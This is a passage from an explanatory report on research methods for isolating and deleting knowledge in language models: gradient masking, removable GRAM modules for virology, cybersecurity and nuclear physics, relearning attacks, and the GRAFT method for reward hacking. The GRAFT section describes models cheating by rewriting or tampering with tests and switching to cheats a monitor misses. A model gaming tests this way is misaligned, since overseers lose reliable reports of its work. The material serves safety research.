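An unlabelled Spanish story can update every parameter, so some Spanish may end up in the part of the model that stays. To measure how much, Shilov and colleagues first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each one's loss on Spanish. They then deleted the forget parameters of a masked model and worked out how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, interpolating between the two closest ordinary models:

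leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run

In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7 per cent. Filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed.

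Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. The researchers repeated the measurement on three smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, and found that larger models leaked less at every rate of missing labels. They kept the number of reserved heads and hidden units fixed, so the lower leakage did not come from reserving a larger share of the network.

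The trend is encouraging, but leakage is a rate, so the equivalent number of leaked tokens also depends on how much text a model trains on. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest. At the same share of missing labels, its leakage would have to be about eight times lower just to keep that number the same.

The measure also counts every rise in the Spanish loss as missing knowledge, including any rise caused by damage from the deletion itself. The researchers skipped the calibration step here to simplify the comparison between sizes, so some of the losses may be superficially high and the leakage understated. The token embeddings have the opposite effect, because they also learned from labelled Spanish and the measure counts what they learned as leakage from the unlabelled stories.

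### What the gradients show about absorption

Absorption would produce low leakage, but low leakage doesn't show that absorption is the cause. The absorption hypothesis more specifically predicts that once the forget parameters have specialised in Spanish, training on a Spanish story should mainly change those parameters, even without a mask.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with complete labels, then ran unseen stories through it without masks and computed the gradient for each story. For each set of parameters, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters so that small and large sets could be compared. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English stories did the reverse. The forget parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

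The retain parameters fit the hypothesis less well. Their gradients from Spanish were nearly as large as those from English, although the low leakage suggests that unlabelled Spanish taught them very little. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. If two stories each push a weight up by 1, it moves by 2, but if one pushes it up and the other pushes it down, it ends up where it began, even though the gradients are the same size in both cases.

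This model had learned from complete labels, so the measurement shows where gradients go after the parameters have specialised but gives little evidence about how they specialise when labels are missing. Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed, as Ward and colleagues found no strong separation of gradient sizes in small reinforcement learning experiments. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* still lists absorption among the explanations that need direct investigation.

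### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. They took their labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which makes real mistakes, and gave each article the single topic with the highest score. Articles labelled as biology, 3.7 per cent of the tokens, were the forget data. A random tenth of the other articles counted as labelled retain data, and the rest as unlabelled.

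An article on a disease or a pesticide may contain a lot of biology without being labeled as biology. The researchers therefore compared the method with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they trained on more of the remaining text.

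At any given loss on general subjects such as history and culture, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. The same was true at any given loss on the three related subjects, medicine, chemistry and environment. By the end of training, the masked model was worse at biology than both filtered models. On the related subjects, it was better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. It had apparently learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter discards, while learning less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did.

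Masking moderately raised the loss on many biology tokens rather than sharply raising it on a few. This suggests that the high average loss does not come from a handful of words that the model had become unable to predict. The researchers repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the forget data, and masking again gave a better trade-off than either filter.

None of this yields a leakage rate, which would require knowing how much biology the other articles contain.

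### What the separation costs

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because each further reduction takes more computation than the last. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained four ordinary models of different sizes on Wikipedia and fitted a curve to their results, with separate constants for each group of test articles:

loss = α · C^(−β)

C is the amount of computation used in training. The curve shows how much computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach a given loss. The compute penalty is the share by which this falls short of what the full-sized ordinary model used:

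penalty = 1 − (ordinary model's loss / this model's loss)^(1/β)

If β were 0.1, for instance, a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the ordinary model's would mean a penalty of 5 per cent, and a penalty of 99 per cent would take a loss 58 per cent higher. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | General subjects | Related subjects | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |
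| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |

A developer wants low numbers in the first two columns and a high one in the last. The paper gives the penalty on general subjects as 5 per cent in some places and 6 per cent in others. That penalty measures slower learning and excludes any extra processor time needed to apply different masks to different examples.

The filters have negative penalties because more text on general subjects replaced the discarded articles. The weakly filtered model performs like an ordinary one trained with 110 per cent of the computation, and the masked model like one trained with 95 per cent. A developer who chose masking over the weak filter would therefore give up about 14 per cent of the effective computation, rather than the 5 per cent lost relative to ordinary training.

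The 99 per cent figure for biology is also less certain than it looks. The smallest model on the curve used about 1.8 per cent as much computation as the largest, so 1 per cent is just outside the range the researchers measured.

Before the forget parameters were deleted, the penalty on biology was already 85 per cent. Labelled biology articles could update only one head and 64 hidden units per block, and the model never learned the subject well. The high loss after deletion therefore partly reflects knowledge the model never acquired.

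This matters mainly to a developer who wants both a safe model and a full version to offer vetted researchers. For that purpose, Shilov and colleagues tried a looser setting with 256 reserved hidden units per block, in which biology articles could also update the down-projections and the token embeddings. The penalty on biology fell to 30 per cent before deletion and was 88 per cent afterwards. The full model was much more capable, but the reduced one kept more biology than a filtered model would have.

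### Comparing ways to mask

The researchers used the same Wikipedia task to check whether masking parameter gradients was the right choice. They trained four alternatives, each with the same number of reserved heads and hidden units:

| Alternative | What labelled biology does outside the forget parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient routing | Trains the layers without masks, and the output matrices in the layers with masks | Trade-off like the weak filter's, but much slower learning |
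| Activation masking | Runs with the retain units switched off, but still trains the output matrices | Trade-off like the weak filter's, with slower learning |
| Shared output matrices | Trains the output matrices of the MLPs and attention | Lower loss on other subjects, worse trade-off than either filter |
| Shared attention | Trains all the attention heads and the MLPs' output matrices | Lower loss on other subjects, worse trade-off than either filter |

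Gradient routing did worst, ending training with losses about equal to those the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through its own training. This supports the argument that blocking the gradient partway through the network disrupts learning in the rest of it. In the two shared versions, forget text also updates some of the parameters that are kept. These models learn other subjects better, but they retain more biology than that improvement justifies.

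Cloud and colleagues had to tune gradient routing carefully to make it work, so it might do better with settings chosen for it. Shilov and colleagues describe the version with shared attention as close to memorization sinks. But sinks use forward gates instead of gradient masks, so we can't tell from this result how well sinks would remove biology.

### How quickly the biology came back

In the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on equal parts of biology and other text. They counted how much biology it took to bring the loss on the subject down to that of the ordinary model. RMU, the post-hoc method that scrambles a finished model's representations of forget data, served as a further comparison:

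| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The training set contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so recovering all the lost knowledge took about two thirds that much text. Recovering only part of it would take less. But the masked model took about as long to learn biology as models trained without the biology articles, and seven times as long as the model treated with RMU.

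The masked model started with a higher loss on general subjects than the filtered models, and a model that is worse at everything might also take longer to relearn biology. To check this, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, when those models were as good at general subjects as the masked model or slightly worse. Out of 9,689 steps, they used the checkpoint at step 8,500 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one.

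The masked model now recovered in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered one, so general weakness does not explain its resistance. But its small lead over weak filtering in the table disappeared. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, before the two curves met. The researchers take this to mean that the method had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

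### Effects on the parameters that remain

Masking may also change how the rest of the network represents a subject. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models in the same Wikipedia setup. One was trained without masking, and the other five used selective gradient masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the steps. The researchers deleted nothing afterwards. For each model, they averaged the final-layer activations over each article to get one vector per article, then compared the vectors for different subjects.

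The longer the masking lasted, the further the biology articles moved from the rest, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from unrelated articles, by about a quarter to a third as much, although the training had treated the related and unrelated articles alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause, since the related articles contain unlabelled biology.

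They then used three post-hoc unlearning methods to remove biology from each model, and compared the damage outside biology at the same rise in biology loss. With two of the methods, one of them RMU, the models with the most separation had about a quarter of the unmasked model's damage. With the third, the damage was lower by a factor of only 1.3, and the margins of error overlapped. Masked training may also have changed the models in other ways, so separation may not be the cause. But the result agrees with Cloud and colleagues' earlier finding that RMU worked better on a model already trained with gradient routing.

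### Small models, safe subjects and finished models

Shilov and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Their largest model had 254 million parameters and an ordinary dense design, while most large open models are mixtures of experts. Spanish and general biology stood in for dangerous knowledge, and biology's share of the training text was probably larger than that of hazardous material. The models were too small to give meaningful answers to questions about weapons, so every result relies on loss, an indirect measure of what a model can do. A user could still supply the missing facts in the prompt.

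Later papers tested related methods on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, though it too measured results by loss. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured results with exam questions and applied the masking rule to large mixture-of-experts models that had already finished pretraining. They added eight new experts to each layer, trained only those experts on hazardous text and only the original ones on general text, and then deleted the new experts.

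One of these models, Intern-S2, originally scored 83.4 per cent on the biology questions of the WMDP benchmark, where guessing gives 25 per cent. With the gradient masks alone, it still scored 68.4 per cent after the deletion. The masks had kept new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts but had not removed the hazardous knowledge already there. Switching the new experts off for general text and training the router to send hazardous text to them lowered the score only to 64.3 per cent. A round of RMU on the remaining parameters then lowered it to 29.6 per cent.

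## Removable modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

Selective gradient masking gives a developer two versions of a model, one with the sensitive subject and one without. A developer with several kinds of customer may want more than two. A vaccine laboratory needs virology but not methods of attacking computer networks, a security firm needs the reverse, and the general public may get neither. Data filtering can produce all these versions, but each one has to be trained from scratch.

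In July 2026 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, published *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The paper introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that produces all the versions of a model in a single training run. Each sensitive subject gets its own small module, and the operator chooses which modules are on for each user.

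### One core and a module for each subject

GRAM keeps the ordinary MLP in every block as the core and adds a much smaller MLP beside it for each subject. They all read the same vector h, and their outputs add up:

output = E_core(h) + Σ_i m_i · E_i(h)

Here m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, whereas DEMix's experts have no common MLP. The core includes the attention heads, the embeddings and everything else that the subjects share. The label on a training batch, rather than a router, determines which modules run and which parameters learn.

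| Training batch | Forward pass | Core | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text, with probability 1 − p_cr | Core only | Learns | No gradient |
| General text, with probability p_cr | Core and one random module | Learns | The random module learns |
| Text on a sensitive subject | Core and that subject's module | Learns with probability p_as | That subject's module learns |
| Unlabelled text | Core and all modules | Learns | All learn |

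After training, the operator switches off the modules for subjects a user should not have access to, or deletes them before releasing the weights. A module can also be partly on. When the researchers gradually raised a module's m_i from 0 to 1 in a trained model, the model's ability in that module's subject rose steadily and its general ability stayed the same.

### Measuring lost knowledge in training time

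Like Shilov and colleagues with their compute penalty, the researchers convert losses into an equivalent amount of training. They record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, falls on each subject during training, and fit a curve to it:

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants. Solving for s gives the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach any given loss:

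steps(loss) = (A / loss)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio divides the steps for the tested model's loss by the steps for the ordinary model's final loss.

Suppose α is 0.1, s₀ is zero, and the ordinary model finishes after 10,000 steps with a loss of 2.50 on virology. Another model has a loss of 2.68 with its virology module switched off. The ratio is (2.50/2.68)^10, or about 0.50, so the ordinary model had reached 2.68 by around step 5,000. A loss only 7 per cent higher thus lowers the ratio from 1 to about 0.5, which is roughly a compute penalty of 50 per cent.

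The ratio should be close to 1 for general text and for the subjects a model keeps. For removed subjects, lower is better, but zero is unrealistic because a model learns the grammar and much of the vocabulary of any subject from general text. A fairer standard is the ratio of a model that never trained on the subject's own texts.

### Two probabilities, tested on children's stories

The first experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and two million short children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Four topics got modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Stories on the other 44 topics served as general text.

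The researchers used these stories to test the two probabilities. The first, p_as, is the auxiliary spread, the chance that the core also learns from a batch on a sensitive topic. The results below are compute ratios, and the last column follows a relearning test:

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
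| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

All four measures rise together. At 0, the core learns nothing from stories on the four topics, not even grammar or plot. At 1, it learns from all of them, and deleting a module removes little.

The main text of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a spread of zero, in which only the virology module learns from virology text and the general weights stay frozen. The paper's main runs, however, used a spread of 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for real subjects, so about half of the virology batches also trained the general weights. In the two-branch network y = a·x + b·x, a spread of 0.5 has the same effect as leaving out half the labels, and a third of what the network learned stays in the branch that the developer keeps.

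The second probability, p_cr, is the core robustness, the chance that a random module is active on general text during training. When p_cr is zero, the modules never train on general stories, so switching one on later interferes with performance on those stories. In that case, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 either way.

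At a value of 1, the core never ran alone during training, so it came to depend on the modules. Switching them all off lowered the ratio on general stories to 0.79. Ghosal and colleagues found the same co-adaptation under strict masking. Running the core alone on some batches prevents most of it.

With moderate settings, GRAM closely matched filtering. When all four modules were off, the ratios were 0.61 for deadlines, 0.69 for aliens, 0.90 for bygone eras and 0.85 for cultural traditions. A model trained only on the other 44 topics scored 0.64, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.84. So neither method removed much knowledge of bygone eras, presumably because a model can learn most of the same things from the remaining stories.

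The model also stayed fluent with the alien module off. Given an opening about a boy who wakes to a strange whirring outside his home, it wrote about a small, glowing alien with the module on and about tiny silver robots in the fields with it off. By contrast, Cloud and colleagues' ablated model had often written broken sentences.

The researchers also increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the total share of text on sensitive topics at 20 per cent. Performance on general stories and on the retained topics hardly changed. Removal became slightly less effective because each module had less text to learn from.

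### Four real subjects in one model

The second experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and about 16 billion tokens of general text, mostly educational web pages and computer code. The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code. Each accounted for about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 per cent of the total.

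The text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics came from scientific papers. A model might predict such papers badly only because it had never seen their format, so the researchers added general scientific papers, processed the same way, to the general text.

Each block had 6,400 hidden units in the core and 640 in each module. The researchers compared GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering meant five separate models, one trained on general text alone and four on general text plus one subject. Low-rank adapters learned each subject after the core had finished training on general text and the researchers had frozen it. MaxEnt is a post-hoc unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. The table gives average compute ratios over the five versions that each method produced:

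| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed knowledge of the subjects almost as well as filtering did, with a fifth of the training computation. Switching on one module increases the MLPs' active parameters by 10 per cent.

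GRAM's lead over filtering on the subjects kept is less meaningful than it looks, because part of it probably comes from the researchers' choice to train GRAM on the sensitive subjects three or four times as often as their share of the data. They also suggest that training on one subject helps with the others, which would favor GRAM because it trains on all four, while each filtered model trains on at most one.

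The averages for removed subjects combine very different results. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. With its cybersecurity module off, the model therefore still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model does three quarters of the way through training.

Leakage into the core explains little of the remaining ability. The adapter model's core had never trained on any of the four sensitive data sets, yet the model still reached 0.72 on cybersecurity with only the virology adapter on. Most of the remaining ability must come from the general text, which no module can isolate. Lisp is the easiest of the four to remove because the researchers had taken it out of the general code.

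### Adapters as a rival, and sixteen versions of a model

In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the adapters did slightly better than GRAM on both the subjects kept and the subjects removed, and clearly better after relearning. They took the same compute to train and had the same number of parameters as GRAM's modules. Like FlexOlmo's experts, they also offer a firmer guarantee, because the core never learns from the sensitive text, whereas GRAM's core learned from half of it.

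An earlier version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which covered models up to 2 billion parameters, said in its abstract that the method preserved capabilities better than adapters. The July results do not support that as a general claim. However, the researchers note that their setting favours adapters, because each subject has little text and the model trains on it only briefly. Adapters may lack the capacity for a much larger body of text.

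The shape of the added parameters seems to matter less than how they are trained. In models with 100 million parameters, the researchers built GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters, and these performed much like GRAM's usual modules. In another test, they fine-tuned small MLPs onto a finished core, and these performed much like adapters trained the same way.

GRAM did better when several subjects were on together. Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. GRAM never had all four modules on during the training of this model, but it still combined them fairly well:

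| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | Adapters, virology on | Adapters, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

With all the adapters on, the model became much worse at general text and at virology. GRAM lost less, but a user with access to every subject would still get a somewhat weaker general model than a user with access to virology alone. The researchers don't have a clear explanation for the difference. One possibility is that GRAM's core learned to work alongside other modules because random ones were switched on during training on general text, whereas each adapter learned to correct the core with no other adapters on.

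The published results cover six of the 16 versions, those with no modules on, only one on, or all four on. The ten versions with two or three modules on remain untested. A provider that needs only a few fixed combinations could also train one adapter on each combination instead of adding adapters together.

### When half the labels are missing

The researchers next trained models with 400 million parameters and removed the labels from a random half of the data. Filtering and adapters treated all unlabelled text as general text, so their cores learned from the unlabelled papers on virology and the other subjects. GRAM ran and trained everything on unlabelled batches, as selective gradient masking does. These are the ratios with every module or adapter deleted:

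| Method | General text | Subjects removed | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed far more, with a small loss in general ability. The researchers attribute this to absorption. But relearning on a small sample of text reduced GRAM's lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09. Much of what GRAM seemed to have removed was therefore easy to restore, while the filtered model gained nothing measurable from the same sample.

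The researchers also found that GRAM needed a different design here to perform well. They reduced the core to 95 per cent of an ordinary MLP's width and each module to 1.25 per cent, so that the model with all modules on was as wide as an ordinary one. A developer would therefore have to know roughly how complete the labels are before choosing module sizes.

The test can't show whether each subject went to its own module, because the researchers deleted all four modules together, and performance would have dropped by the same amount if the subjects had been mixed among them. Mixing was possible because all four modules were on for every unlabelled batch, so the cybersecurity module could learn virology from unlabelled virology papers. The project page for *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* cites the drop as evidence that modules unrelated to a text learn far less from it than the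 relevant one. Keeping the subjects separate matters for access control, because a security firm with only the cybersecurity module on should not get virology as well.

### The size of the attack

The relearning test simulates an attacker who obtains a model without its modules and tries to train the knowledge back in. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from a removed subject (about half a million tokens). They trained for up to 200 passes over this sample and recorded the lowest loss on other texts.

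MaxEnt failed against this attack. Its ratio on removed subjects almost doubled, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removing it. GRAM's removal was nearly as durable as filtering's.

Half a million tokens is about 1.3 per cent of the text on each subject in the training data. The researchers describe an adversary with this much data as limited, and they expect a larger attack to restore part of the knowledge even in a filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtered models against attacks using up to 300 million tokens, almost 600 times as much. Nobody appears to have published an attack of that size on GRAM.

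The test results also apply only if the modules have been removed. As with memorization sinks, anyone who steals the full set of weights can switch the modules back on.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The last experiment repeated the comparison at seven sizes and increased the training text in proportion, from about 1 billion tokens for the smallest model to 100 billion for the largest. In these versions the virology module was on and the other three were off. The filtered models likewise trained on general text and virology. The table gives compute ratios for five of the sizes:

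| Parameters | Virology kept, GRAM | Other three removed, GRAM | Other three removed, filtering | After relearning, GRAM | After relearning, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 200 million | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 800 million | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 1.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

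On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The researchers suggest that specialised papers mainly teach a small model general features of language that it can also learn from general text, while a large model has already learned those features and gains more from the specialised content.

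The blog version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes this trend as one for removed virology, but the paper's runs kept virology and removed the other three subjects, so they don't show how the removal of virology changes with model size. The blog post also cautions that the ratios are relative, and that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

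The growing resistance to relearning also calls for caution, because the attack used half a million tokens at every model size. For the smallest model, that was more than a fifth of the training text on each subject, and the attack made the model better at the removed subjects than an ordinary one. For the largest model, half a million tokens was about 0.2 per cent. An attacker who used more text against a larger model might do better than the results in the table.

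The adapters followed the same trend. At all seven sizes they removed slightly more than GRAM, before and after relearning, while GRAM did slightly better on general text.

The virology ratio of 1.51 at 5 billion parameters is an anomaly. Taken literally, it means an ordinary model would need about 50% more training to match GRAM on virology. The researchers attribute the anomaly to a change in how they assembled batches.

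A large batch does not fit into a processor's memory, so the program processes it in smaller groups and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. In the smaller GRAM models, all the groups in an update contained the same kind of data, such as virology. This made the models learn the sensitive subjects less well, so the researchers trained them on those subjects three or four times as often.

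At 5 billion parameters, the researchers mixed different kinds of text within a training step. To keep a group of text from updating a module it should not train, they ran that module on detached copies of its weights, so gradients still reached earlier layers but not those weights. This removed the original problem, but they left the extra virology training in place, so the model learned too much virology.

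A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. With the extra training off, mixing the groups raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed its ratio on removed subjects (0.70 and 0.69). The anomaly therefore probably doesn't affect the removal figures at 5 billion parameters. But the researchers ran that test only once. They also trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, compared with three at the smaller sizes, so the results don't show how much the largest models vary between runs.

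### Use in released models

In its July summary, Anthropic said it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and was not sure it ever would. The method would complicate the training of a large model, and the researchers have not tested whether the modules stay separate when further training turns the model into an assistant. They also measured only loss, not performance on tasks such as answering questions about viruses. GRAM shares some limits with filtering. A sensitive subject may overlap too much with a useful one, and a model may infer the missing knowledge from material in a prompt.

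Since then, interest has centred on models with public weights, whose developers can't monitor users or withdraw a release. Later in July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the research as a possible way to make such models safer. AE Studio's newsletter from the same weeks, *GRAM momentum edition*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* article in which the company's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, proposes that the United States build the most capable open model in the world and remove the dangerous modules before release.

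No developer appears to have announced a released model that uses GRAM. Anthropic gives different users different access by other means. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

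## Gradient routing against reward hacking in reinforcement learning

The methods described so far separate subjects, such as Spanish or virology, in text that exists before training begins. A model that learns by reinforcement generates its own training data, and it may cheat in some of its attempts at a task. In October 2026 Ward and colleagues introduced GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which collects the tendency to cheat in parameters that the developer later deletes. GRAFT targets a disposition rather than a capability, in the terms Cloud and colleagues used for their gridworld, so the finished model should no longer tend to cheat, though it may still be able to.

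### Why a penalty can favour the cheating it misses

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a score, called the reward, that only approximates what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as training that shifts a model towards outputs that score higher but are actually worse. For example, a model that has to write code to pass a test may rewrite the test instead.

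Developers commonly use a monitor, such as a keyword detector or a second language model, to flag suspected cheating, then subtract a penalty from the reward. The monitor's mistakes then become part of the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor useful early in training may therefore miss the cheating that emerges later.

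Under GRPO, the training method Ward and colleagues used, penalizing the cheats a monitor catches can strengthen the reinforcement of those it misses. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which this example ignores.) Suppose four attempts at a hard puzzle include two honest failures with a reward of 0 and two successful cheats with a reward of 1. The average is 0.5, so each cheat is 0.5 above it. If the monitor flags one cheat and a penalty of 2 lowers its reward to −1, the average falls to 0. The flagged cheat is now 1 below the average, but the unflagged one is 1 above it, so its reinforcement doubles.

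How much this matters depends on whether the monitor's errors follow a pattern the model can learn. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors matched or beat real monitors of similar accuracy. Penalties based on a real monitor can also work well. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a penalty with a stronger monitor cut cheating from 95.9 to 4.0 per cent of passing attempts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

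### Two adapters, one of them temporary

GRAFT freezes a pretrained model and adds two small MLPs of equal size, called adapters, beside the existing MLP in every block. Each block sums the outputs of all three. After training, the developer deletes one of them, the forget adapter, and keeps the other, the retain adapter. In the main experiment, each adapter had 64 hidden units per block, and together they added about 0.7 per cent to the model's 8 billion parameters.

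The model attempts its tasks with both adapters on. Both adapters learn from each attempt unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the forget adapter learns, with its gradient doubled. Flagged attempts keep their full reward, so training doesn't favour attempts that escape the monitor. Doubling the gradient makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, flagged cheating would be reinforced less than unflagged cheating, and the monitor would act as an indirect penalty.

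Ward and colleagues also leave flagged attempts out of the group average. Flagged attempts tend to have high rewards, so including them left the retain adapter learning mainly from below-average attempts and made the finished model less stable. In the group of four, the three unflagged attempts average 0.33, so the undetected cheat among them gets a push of +0.67, compared with +0.5 if there were no monitor. This push also reaches the retain adapter, so masking the flagged attempts can't by itself keep undetected cheating out of the finished model. Any protection against it has to come from the forget adapter's effect on the rest of training.

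Some training steps, called anchor steps, turn the forget adapter off so that the model also trains in its final form. In the main experiment, these steps used separate tasks that offered no way to cheat, and they supplied 64 of every 1,088 attempts.

GRAFT needs its modified version of Adam, which takes the divisor from the unmasked gradients, to preserve the difference in step size between the two adapters. For example, suppose the monitor flags 90 per cent of attempts, and every attempt would give a certain weight the same gradient. Such a weight gets 0.1 times the usual gradient in the retain adapter and 1.9 times (0.1 + 2 · 0.9) in the forget adapter. Ordinary Adam would move both by a full step. With the modified divisor, the steps are 0.1 and 1.9 times the usual size, as intended.

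The researchers chose MLPs because low-rank adapters separated the behaviour less well in their tests. Two low-rank adapters both correct the same weight matrix. If each could make any correction, training on an unflagged attempt would change both identically, and they would learn similar things. Roland and colleagues, though, had found little difference between MLPs and low-rank adapters in GRAM.

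### Arithmetic puzzles with an editable test

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the model has to write an expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. Given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, for example, it could answer 44 + 19 + 35. The model returns its solution together with the code that tests it, and earns the full reward if the solution passes. It can therefore earn the reward by tampering with the test or the puzzle. The monitor flagged every attempt that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheating.

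The researchers first fine-tuned the model so that it would discover cheating more consistently, after which it cheated on 4.7 per cent of attempts. They then trained it eight times with GRAFT and three times with each alternative, and measured honest skill on a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible.

With no intervention, the model cheated on most attempts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the average rate of honest solutions fell far below the starting model's. With a reward penalty, the model stopped cheating in the way the monitor could detect but cheated in another way on about 26 per cent of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that this model was honest. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

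During training with GRAFT, the model used the detectable kind of cheating on up to 38 per cent of attempts. When the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6 per cent. According to the paper's text, honest solutions rose by about 16 percentage points over the starting model, though figures in its appendix (79.2 and 60.2 per cent) imply a rise of 19.

The control without routing solved about as many puzzles honestly as GRAFT, but it still cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts after deletion. Training only on the anchor tasks, which were programming problems from the website LeetCode, did not teach the model to cheat, but it improved puzzle solving only slightly.

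Two other methods encourage the unwanted behaviour during training and then remove the encouragement. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction that permits or requests cheating, and preventative steering adds a vector to the model's activations. With both methods, the model still cheated sometimes and solved fewer puzzles honestly than with GRAFT. But when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, the model solved about the same number of puzzles honestly with every method, and it cheated as little with inoculation prompting as with GRAFT.

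To find out how general the forget adapter's contents were, the researchers tested the model on two sets of programming problems, both changed to allow cheating:

| Version of the model | LeetCode, cheating | LeetCode, hidden tests passed | HumanEval, cheating | HumanEval, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 28.7% | 1.4% | 60.5% |
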